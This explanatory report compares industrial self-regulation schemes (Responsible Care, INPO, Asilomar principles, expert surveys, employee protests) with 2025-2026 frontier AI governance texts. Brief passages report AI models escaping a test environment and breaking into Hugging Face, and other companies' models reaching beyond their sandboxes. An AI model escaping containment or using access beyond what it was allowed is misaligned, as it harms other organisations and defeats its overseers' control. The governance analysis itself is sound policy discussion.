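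Firms with poor scores were more likely to be members, as were large firms and those with well-known names. After 1990, members improved their scores by 0.045 points a year less than non-members, about a ninth of the standard deviation of annual changes. King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began. Non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members' annual improvement rose by less than 2 percentage points.

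This doesn't show that joining made a company worse. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though that test could use only firms that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, or have had fewer easy improvements left to make. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, possibly because the programme drew critical attention to the companies outside it. Still, the study makes it hard to believe that membership on its own sped up improvement.

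The association later tightened the programme. An industry ​representative told the student newspaper the Duke Chronicle that the association had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security scheme with outside verification (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002).

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, from 1979

American nuclear utilities chose a much stricter arrangement after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979. That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their own plants. INPO describes how it works in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), published by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States is a member. INPO sets standards that often exceed legal requirements,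 and it sends a team to each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers on loan from other utilities, and INPO expected to use about 650 of them in 2025.

INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will talk openly about problems, but chief executives have to attend a meeting about the results, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the company's chief executive, then with its board, and can finally suspend the company's membership. INPO also makes sure that the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company has failed to report. King and Lenox found that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

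Plant owners had several reasons to put up with this. They feared that another accident anywhere would turn the public against all of them. Reddy, who writes a newsletter, explains that they would also have to help pay for it, because the Price-Anderson Act, the US law on nuclear liability, makes every operator contribute once the damage from a major accident exceeds private insurance. INPO also passes its reports to the industry's mutual insurer, so its findings affect members' premiums. The blogger Devanney claims that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively compulsory.

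Inspections could also save money. An INPO executive told Camacho (*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, 2026) that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. MIT researchers estimated in 1998 that INPO's work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the nuclear industry an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told Camacho that inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own safety body, are far more intrusive than his agency's. But the NRC oversaw the same plants throughout, so it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement INPO produced.

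### Do the same conditions hold for frontier AI?

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Simpson, Ortega and Trager concluded from studying aviation and nuclear power that voluntary safety schemes can play an important part in governing frontier AI. A 2025 review, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, found similar optimism among writers who want national AI safety rules to build on nuclear ones. Homeland Security News Wire is more sceptical, observing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. The research organisation RAND, which examined seven American compliance regimes, also questions whether self-regulation is adequate under competitive pressure. Whether self-regulation can work for AI depends on which conditions from these earlier cases also apply to it.

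| Case | Who had to agree | Commercial stakes | Loss shared after one accident | Visibility of breaches | Funder or regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | A handful of laboratories | Credit, research money | Danger to everyone from a German bomb | High | None |
| Recombinant DNA | A young research field | Low | Public trust, future funding | Fairly high | NIH, through grants |
| Responsible Care | About 180 firms | High | Reputation | Low inside the programme, though emissions were public | No formal link |
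| INPO | Every US nuclear operator, now 22 members | High, with limited competition | Reputation and direct payments | High to inspectors, low to the public | NRC and insurers |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | Five to seven companies | Very high | Uncertain | Releases visible, training mostly hidden | EU law, mostly voluntary at US federal level |

Self-regulation in frontier AI looks promising in one respect, which is that few companies would be involved. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects an AI self-regulator to have about a dozen members, whereas the body that American stockbrokers must join has more than 3,000. A dozen companies are much easier to watch. But the fission scheme also involved very few groups, and one refusal was enough to end it.

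One refusal undermines some principles more than others. Secrecy fails as soon as one laboratory publishes, but inspections still protect the plants that accept them. Likewise, a rule requiring outside testing does some good even if one company stays out. An agreement to slow down is more like secrecy, because a company that refuses can take the lead from those that comply.

The comparison with earlier industries is least favourable to AI on commercial stakes. The scholar Joseph Rees, cited by King and Lenox, observed that government regulation had reduced competition between nuclear utilities, which made it easier for them to help one another. Homeland Security News Wire notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, by contrast, are fighting for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It adds that Boeing hid the limitations of its 737 Max while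 trying to catch up with Airbus.

An arrangement that already works can survive competition. INPO reports in the NRC document that utilities kept sharing safety information after some of them began to compete, but by then they had evidence that inspections kept plants running. Outside testing might likewise save an AI company from an expensive failure, but it is hard to see how pacing could recover its cost in the same way.

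An accident at one AI company could bring regulation or public anger on all of them. Amodei's call for pacing followed incidents in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, and his rivals' support for it suggests they see some common danger. But customers can leave a careless AI company for a careful one, so a moderate accident at one company might even help its rivals.

The chemical industry's experience shows that even a strong common interest isn't enough to make self-regulation work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) attributes this to free riding: the whole industry suffers when self-regulation fails, so each firm is tempted to leave the effort to others. Nuclear operators also suffer for each other's mistakes, but they inspect one another and face higher insurance premiums for poor results. King and Lenox suspect that such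 checks explain much of the difference between the nuclear industry's INPO and the chemical industry's Responsible Care. Two cases can't settle the matter, because the nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition.

Copying the insurance arrangement would be difficult. Thomas points out that private insurers offer nuclear plants policies of only $500 million, and that an AI company might ignore the risk of a catastrophe it could never pay for.

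**Visibility of breaches.** Anyone can see when a company releases a model, but outsiders usually can't see how the company trained it or uses it internally. Embedded evaluators could do some of the work of INPO's inspection teams. Engineers from rival companies could not easily do this job, though, because they would learn trade secrets. Thomas suggests that companies instead lend staff to committees that write the rules for audits, which would expose fewer secrets. INPO keeps its reports confidential to encourage candour, but if AI evaluators did the same, the public could not check whether companies were keeping their promises. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law made factories publish their emissions.

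**Some of these efforts had a funder or regulator behind them.** Biologists needed NIH grants, and nuclear operators knew that INPO could call in the NRC. Neither Responsible Care nor the failed fission scheme had comparable backing. According to the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later found in research on other industries that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government action, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. The fission censorship of 1940 is a partial exception because the government took no part, though the physicists believed they were close to war.

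Frontier AI companies don't depend on public grants, and President Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown. Thomas therefore proposes that Congress require these companies to join a self-regulatory body, overseen by a federal agency that could overrule it. He would build this body on the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that every major American developer except xAI had joined by April 2026.

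Reactor startups may now resemble AI companies more than the old utilities do. Many have founders from Silicon Valley and are hurrying to bring new designs to market. Camacho found that of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Another, Oklo, which OpenAI's Sam Altman supports, hoped to join within the year. An adviser to a third, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small reactors.

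## What AI researchers agree on and how employees press for it

Frontier AI companies depend on researchers and engineers whom they cannot easily replace. If most of these people share a principle and are willing to act on it, their employers will find it harder to drop. Researchers have agreed on quite a lot since 2017, though mostly in general terms, and far more have signed statements than have acted on them.

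### The 90% rule at Asilomar

The best-known list of principles for AI research comes from a conference held on 5–8 January 2017 at Asilomar, where biologists had debated recombinant DNA in 1975. More than 100 researchers and other guests attended. The organiser was the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks from new technology. Its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the list was made. Staff condensed published views on how to manage AI into a draft list, asked the attendees for changes before the meeting and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups added principles, improved others and sometimes wrote competing versions of the same one. The organisers then polled all attendees on every version and kept only principles that at least 90% supported.

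Twenty-three principles passed. Gizmodo reported that the discussions were often contentious before a consensus emerged. Five of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are about research itself:

1. The goal of research should be beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence.
2. Investment in AI should come with funding for research on how to make it beneficial.
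3. AI researchers and policy-makers should have a constructive exchange.
4. Researchers and developers should have a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency.
5. "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards."

The fifth principle, Race Avoidance, deals directly with race dynamics, and some of the people best placed to act on it endorsed it. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk were already among the list's supporters when it had a little over 800, according to GeekWire. Musk was then co-chair of OpenAI, and Anthropic and xAI did not exist yet. The list eventually gathered 5,720 signatures, including 1,797 from AI and robotics researchers, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*.

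*Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quoted Musk that August as saying that AI companies "kind of have to race", because a competitor would otherwise crush them. This view is compatible with his endorsement if the companies are in an assurance game, where each prefers that all cooperate but will race if it expects the others to.

Under the 90% rule, eleven people in a room of 100 could block any sentence, so the drafters had to satisfy nearly everyone. The wording that passed would have been easy for reluctant participants to accept. The Race Avoidance principle doesn't mention slowing down, list safety standards, provide a test for whether a team has cut corners, or advise a team whose rival refuses to cooperate. The word "must" appears in only three of the 23 principles, each time with a qualifier that readers can interpret as they like. The use of personal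 data must not "unreasonably" curtail liberty, planning for risks must be "commensurate" with their expected impact, and AI systems that improve themselves must be under "strict" control.

In Principle 19, the attendees cited their lack of consensus about how capable AI might become as a reason to avoid strong assumptions about its upper limits. Dan Weld, a computer scientist who signed the list, told the organisers that he agreed with the statement but disliked its apparent hint that superhuman AI was close. Others thought the principles covered too little. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two principles on transparency dealt only with the causes of harm and with judicial decisions.

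The organisers' account omits the rejected versions, so readers can only infer the threshold's effect from the ones that were adopted. Some vagueness was probably unavoidable. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, described the meeting as an attempt to set standards in a field with "no cohesive identity", according to Stanford CIS's *These 23 Principles Could Help Us Avoid an AI Apocalypse*.

The text also left unresolved some conflicts that companies would have to face later. *Research Principles*, a commentary for lawyers, points out that a culture of transparency is at odds with the trade secrecy many companies rely on, and predicts that the tension will grow as several of them approach a breakthrough. The computer scientist Susan Craw told Conn that Race Avoidance would be hard to police unless people accepted it.

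Six years later, the heads of the leading companies signed something even less demanding. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei all backed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, according to CAIS's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. It required nothing specific of its signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign it.

### A survey of 51 experts

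A signature under 23 principles doesn't show how strongly the signer supports each one. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI tried to measure support for more specific practices. For *New Survey*, they asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Fifty-one experts replied.

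On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each practice, and all but one of the practices had majority support. Agreement reached 98% for several, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, having outsiders audit a model before its release, and red teaming, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses.

The full paper, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), shows that the experts were least enthusiastic about some of the practices that bear most directly on racing. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), warning rival companies before releasing a powerful model had the lowest average score, 0.4. Not releasing models far more capable than any existing one, which is close to a rule for pacing, had the second lowest, 0.6, and drew the most outright disagreement, at 16.2%.

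Averages for four of the less popular practices differed between the groups:

| Practice before release | All | AI companies | Academia | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify a government | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Notify people the model will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Let rival companies' researchers examine the model | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify rival companies | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

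Company staff seemed more willing to give rivals access to their models than to tell a government about them. They also supported pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear less strongly than the other experts did (1.4 against 1.9). But only 25 respondents worked at AI companies, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Across all 50 practices, company staff agreed with the practices more than the other groups did.

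This is not a forecast of what companies will do. The researchers chose people with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a probable bias towards people they knew. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic, and none was the chief executive of a frontier developer. The researchers also suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement. A person can support outside audits without having decided who should do them, how long they should take, or when the company should start.

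A more basic problem is that the survey didn't ask whether a company should follow a practice when its rivals might not, which could put it at a disadvantage. Respondents rated what "AGI labs" should do, which invites them to imagine all the companies doing it.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a larger survey, carried out later in 2023, of people with no special connection to safety. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. About 70% wanted AI safety research to have higher priority. But they were divided on which rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with roughly 35% choosing a slower rate and 38% a faster one. Both surveys predate the incidents of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

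### What doctors have and AI researchers lack

Agreement on principles works better in some professions than in others. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford researcher Brent Mittelstadt compared AI development with medicine, whose ethical principles many AI statements resemble. He argued that AI development lacked four things that help doctors act on theirs:

- common aims, with a duty to put the patient's interests first
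- a long professional history that has produced shared norms
- proven methods for turning principles into practice
- legal and professional accountability

Mittelstadt thought that without these, agreement on broad principles could hide deep disagreement about what those principles require. Seven years later, some of his premises apply to frontier developers better than others do.

The premise about aims still holds, because a company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, whereas a doctor has a duty to the patient. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This legal form requires directors to balance profit against a stated public purpose, but only shareholders can enforce that requirement in court. Google and Meta are ordinary companies with no such requirement.

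Shared norms have probably developed the most. Lin's remark that the field lacked an identity referred to a loose collection of academics, engineers and philosophers. Frontier research now happens in a few companies whose employees often move between them, and more than a thousand of these employees endorsed a joint statement in July 2026. Still, nobody needs a licence or recognised training to work on a frontier model, and employees who share a worry have agreed on much less than a code of conduct.

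Methods have also improved, since developers now have safety frameworks and standard tests for dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear whether these are proven. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability at the time, so the safety test itself led to the break-in.

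Companies are now partly accountable, mainly under European law, but individual researchers hardly are. No body can stop an AI researcher from working, whereas a doctor who seriously breaks the rules can lose the right to practise. Mittelstadt recommended licensing the developers of high-risk AI and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than of individuals. The second recommendation suits frontier AI well, because a researcher may have firm principles but no say in whether a model goes on sale.

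### Principles from a former insider

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams trying to ensure that people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and then resigned. His *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024) contains eight principles for people who may be biased, misinformed or under pressure. He doesn't trust such people, himself included, to judge each case by its likely consequences, because scientists had plausible arguments of that kind for joining the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb.

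Two principles concern decisions that could lead to disaster. The first is that decision-makers should seek authority as broad and legitimate as circumstances allow, and at least involve someone without a conflict of interest. The second is that they should not impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit. Saunders ranks evidence from mathematical proof, which he thinks is impossible for AI, down to "vibes". He considers it unacceptable to find a dangerous behaviour, patch only that behaviour and release the system without understanding the cause.

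Four more principles apply to racing, which he defines as justifying an otherwise harmful act on the grounds that the world is better off if you win. A company in a race should:

- write down in advance when it would stop, and plan how
- keep checking how close its rivals really are
- weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing
- seriously try alternatives such as negotiation

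The advice to check on rivals can be consistent with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, even though knowing everyone's strength can make the race more dangerous in that model. A leader with a large enough lead chooses total safety in the model, but only if it knows about the lead. Saunders has that case in mind, because the Americans kept building the bomb after Germany was no longer close.

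The last two principles are to avoid giving power to unaccountable people or structures, and to notice when you can no longer uphold your own principles. Saunders thinks the safest response in that case is usually to leave.

He measured OpenAI against this list. An early draft of its Preparedness Framework left open whether the company would release a system it had rated a "Critical" risk. Saunders and several colleagues objected, and OpenAI added a commitment not to release systems rated "High" or "Critical" unless it could reduce the risk. He gives the company credit for that. But the chief executive could still overrule the internal safety group, and Saunders saw almost no serious attempt to avoid racing. He lost his remaining trust over agreements that threatened departing employees with losing shares worth millions of dollars if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these terms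 after they became public in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed by them and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

Saunders criticized Anthropic over SB 1047, a proposed California law on frontier AI. Anthropic persuaded legislators to remove a new state body that would have advised the attorney general, arguing that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm smaller developers. Saunders thought Anthropic should have tried to improve the body instead, since it could have represented the public in risky decisions. He acknowledged some good faith in Anthropic's later conclusion that companies could tolerate the amended bill. He judged OpenAI, which opposed the bill, more harshly. When he made similar criticisms that summer, OpenAI said he had misrepresented its position.

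Other readers questioned the principles themselves. Saunders had suggested that benefits might need to outweigh risks ten times over. One critic answered that, under this rule, most honest developers could never take any action that might cause great harm. Saunders dropped the figure and proposed instead that developers be about 95% sure that an action does more good than harm, after allowing for their own bias. Another critic doubted that a company should answer to the broadest possible audience, because the public often misunderstands what a company tells it, and the company then says less. This critic thought a small group that examines the company closely, in a way the public can follow, might do better. Saunders conceded that he had perhaps been too idealistic, but still wanted companies to answer to at least a slightly wider audience than they do now.

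### How employees gain influence

Saunders and his colleagues changed a company policy by arguing inside the company. Employees can also refuse particular work, publish a letter or leave. All of these methods work mainly because the company would find it hard to do without those employees. As in the two-company example, the loss of staff can be enough to make keeping a promise the better choice for a company. Employees who leave can reduce the losses of a company that is alone in keeping its promise by joining it, but they may make the race worse if they join a more reckless rival.

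The 2018 protest at Google is the clearest success. Google was helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage in a programme called Project Maven. Several thousand employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the work and promise never to build technology for war, and about a dozen resigned. Nine engineers separately refused to build a security feature that Google needed for sensitive government contracts. In June Google announced it would not renew the Maven contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons. In October it also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit those principles.

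The employees had made a specific demand, and the Maven contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, so Google could afford to give in. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors. Google removed its pledge on weapons in 2025.

OpenAI's employees showed much greater power in November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman, saying he was not consistently candid with it. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned, and he was back within days. The staff had defeated the one body that could overrule the chief executive. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of employee shares in doubt. Employees with scarce skills have power over their company, but they may use it to protect the company's growth.

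In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Saunders, published a letter about a "right to warn". They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to create an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts, to support open criticism, and not to punish staff who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI had already begun releasing former employees from their agreements because of the earlier publicity, but the letter put the wider problem on the public record. In 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers. The signatories deserve at most some of the credit, since legislators had included similar protections in SB 1047 before the letter appeared.

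"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had far more support and asked less of employers. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed it, asking the US government to support an international effort to work out ways to slow AI development, particularly once AI systems begin to design their successors. As Nolan notes, they did not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told her that they wanted only the option of a pause later.

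Senior managers signed as well, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Anca Dragan, who had signed the Asilomar principles as an assistant professor, signed this time as Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The managers' signatures gave the statement weight in Washington, but they also make it hard to describe the statement as pressure on management. Support was uneven across companies. Of the 1,134 people who signed on the first day, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Of the signatories, 267 withheld their names, which suggests that some employees still saw a risk in speaking openly.

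The statement made pacing a respectable position inside the companies, and Amodei's essay on the subject followed about six weeks later. It is unclear how much the statement contributed to the essay, because the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the same people. The statement did not persuade President Trump.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in early September 2026, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested. Giving up the shares made his warning more credible than a signature, since most people give up little by signing. Amodei published his essay within days, but the timing alone doesn't show that Coxon influenced it. A single departure also rarely slows a large company.

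Resignations can also weaken dissent inside a company. Saunders observed that many, and perhaps all, of the people who spoke up in the argument about "Critical" systems later left OpenAI. The colleagues who remain may be less inclined to object, and the company can hire replacements who already accept its policy. Employees who stay and protest can lose their jobs. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract.

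Employees may also become easier to replace. According to Nolan, Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude was writing most of the code added to the company's software. If AI systems also take over more of the research, a company could lose many of its researchers without falling behind. Employees would then have the least influence over how companies handle self-improving AI at the time such systems arrive.

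## How principles are drafted so that companies accept them

Employees can press a company to take principles seriously, but the company must eventually accept or reject a particular text. Its decision depends partly on the wording and partly on who is asking. Between July 2025 and December 2026, the leading developers responded to four texts on advanced AI, which differ greatly in length, detail and legal weight.

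### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Act states these duties broadly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they have to obey the Act either way. A company that signs and follows the Code can more simply show regulators that it complies with the Act.

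The European Commission organised the drafting and appointed 13 independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to write the text. About 1,000 companies, researchers and campaign groups took part. The work began in September 2024, went through three public drafts and ended on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Model developers commented alongside the other participants and also had separate workshops with the experts. The first drafts contained promising advances in managing the risks of frontier AI, according to *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security institute RUSI.

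The Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most capable models. Each must write a safety framework and assess at least four dangers:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The developer must send the EU's AI Office its assessment of each model and reports of serious incidents, the gravest within two days. It must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for a suitable evaluator and found none.

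The Code's main omission is a common limit on risk. Each company defines and justifies its own levels of danger, so two companies can both comply while stopping at different levels. The text also became milder in at least one place during drafting. An early version required every signatory to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft moved it to a list of risks that companies should only consider.

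OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral AI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, though Google warned that the Code and the AI Act might slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI called the copyright rules an overreach and signed only the safety chapter, which it could do because the drafters had divided the Code into chapters that companies could sign separately. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories in August 2025.

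### The White House Accord

President Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord is two pages long and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

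1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

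The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

It is unclear who wrote the accord or how long the negotiations took. The signing came less than three weeks after Amodei published his essay on pacing, so if the essay prompted the accord, the companies and the White House agreed on it quickly. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the September accord the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and reports that the White House later set deadlines for carrying it out.

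The four layers are fairly specific about who should check whom, but much less so about what the checkers should look for. According to Infosecurity Magazine's summary, the accord does not define a dangerous level of capability or make release depend on the auditor's findings. The auditor's report goes to a committee of the company's own board, and the public may never see it.

The clause about breaking into other systems probably met little resistance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, and none of them wanted it to happen again.

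### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting on the third text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on 9 November 2026. About 50 political leaders, executives and researchers took part, many by video. The meeting continued contacts between leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). If drafting began at the summit, it took a little under five months. It is again unclear how much of the text the companies wrote.

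Developers that sign the Call promise to:

- tell the public about their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks
- let qualified independent experts evaluate the models
- have a way to shut the models down
- strengthen their internal oversight

All the signatories promise to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models and to publish the non-sensitive results in standard formats in one public repository. They will also improve early warnings of serious incidents. Governments also promise to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, partly to give companies legal certainty.

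The Call contains no sanctions or compulsory deadlines, according to Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA*. It provides for stopping a model but gives no international authority the power to order this. It also doesn't address the technical difficulty of stopping a system running on many servers at once.

Ten companies signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026), which takes its list from the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists four civil society organisations and six states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026).

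Taking part in the meeting did not mean accepting the principles. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone joined the discussions, but *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, by the German news agency dpa-AFX, lists none of their countries among the signatories. ABC Color counted executives from only seven companies at the meeting, so at least three of the ten that signed had no executive there.

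### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III invited AI executives to Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that works on transatlantic relations, then ran the negotiations and published ten principles on 4 December. LaCasse reports that the talks took about two months and that Ditchley drafted the text. The companies could still have helped develop it by proposing and rejecting wording. The King acknowledged "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement".

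At the September meeting, Huang argued that each company should be responsible for deploying its own models safely, and he opposed a coordinated pause, according to Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026). The published principles recommend prudence at the frontier but don't appear to ask for a pause. That alone doesn't prove that Huang's objection kept one out.

Several of the principles are general, such as that AI must serve people and the environment and should be "safe, honest and transparent by design". Others are surprisingly firm, including that "technical power confers no right to govern." Another requires humans to make any decision to kill or convict people or to deny them care or liberty, and approving a machine's choice as a formality is not enough. The text also proposes international agreement on red lines for bioweapons, AI that copies itself without permission and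 attacks on critical systems, but it does not provide for enforcement or require reporting.

Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft "signatories", while Freedom Bunker reports that the companies agreed to the principles but that none has formally signed them. Both cite the BBC. LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the firms "have agreed on" the principles, which is consistent with either account.

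It is more likely that nobody signed. IT-Online's account of the launch, which closely follows Ditchley's own wording, does not mention signatures. Royal sources told the news agency PA that the companies had shown voluntary support by helping with the draft and attending the reception. Signatures would have been better evidence of support, so the sources would presumably have mentioned them if there were any. If nobody signed, the companies have endorsed the principles, but there is no evidence yet that any has made them company policy.

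The choice of guests fits this reading. Liam Booth-Smith, who leads Anthropic's policy work in the region, represented the company at the Buckingham Palace launch, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI's programme for working with governments, represented OpenAI. Most signatories of the White House Accord were chief executives. A policy executive can praise a text on the company's behalf but usually can't order its engineers to delay a model.

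### Which texts the leading developers accepted

| | EU Code of Practice | White House Accord | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | European Commission | President Trump | President Macron | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation |
| Companies' part in the drafting | Comments and separate workshops | Unclear | Unclear | Confidential talks |
| Time taken | More than nine months | Unclear, perhaps under three weeks | Up to five months | Two to three months |
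| What it asks | Safety framework, risk assessment, outside evaluation, reports to the regulator | Internal controls, outside auditor, board committee | Public disclosure, outside evaluation, means of shutdown, incident warnings | Human control, safety by design, fair sharing of benefits |
| What it leaves out | Common risk limits | Risk limits, conditions for release, penalties | Risk limits, deadlines, penalties | Methods, reporting, enforcement |
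| Accepted | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral AI and others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and six others | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and others, probably without signing |
| Accepted in part | xAI | None | None | None known |
| Refused or absent | Meta refused | Chinese developers absent | Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia absent | Meta and xAI apparently absent |

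Mild wording alone does not win acceptance, as the table shows. All five American frontier developers signed the accord, which asks for outside auditors. Three accepted the Code in full and one in part, although it is by far the longest and most demanding of the four texts. Three endorsed the Dumfries House Principles, the mildest of the four, and only two signed the Paris Call.

The consequences of refusing probably explain much of this. Meta declined to sign the Code but must still comply with the AI Act, so signing adds fewer obligations than the Code's length suggests. Refusing the accord would have meant publicly turning down the president of the country where all these companies are based. Staying out of the Paris Call loses a company some goodwill in France.

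Factors other than wording may also explain which companies signed. The three texts of autumn 2026 came after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, which may have made every company more willing to sign something. The Code came a year earlier, before these break-ins. Some absent companies may not have been invited. The four texts differ in too many ways to work out how much of the result is due to the wording.

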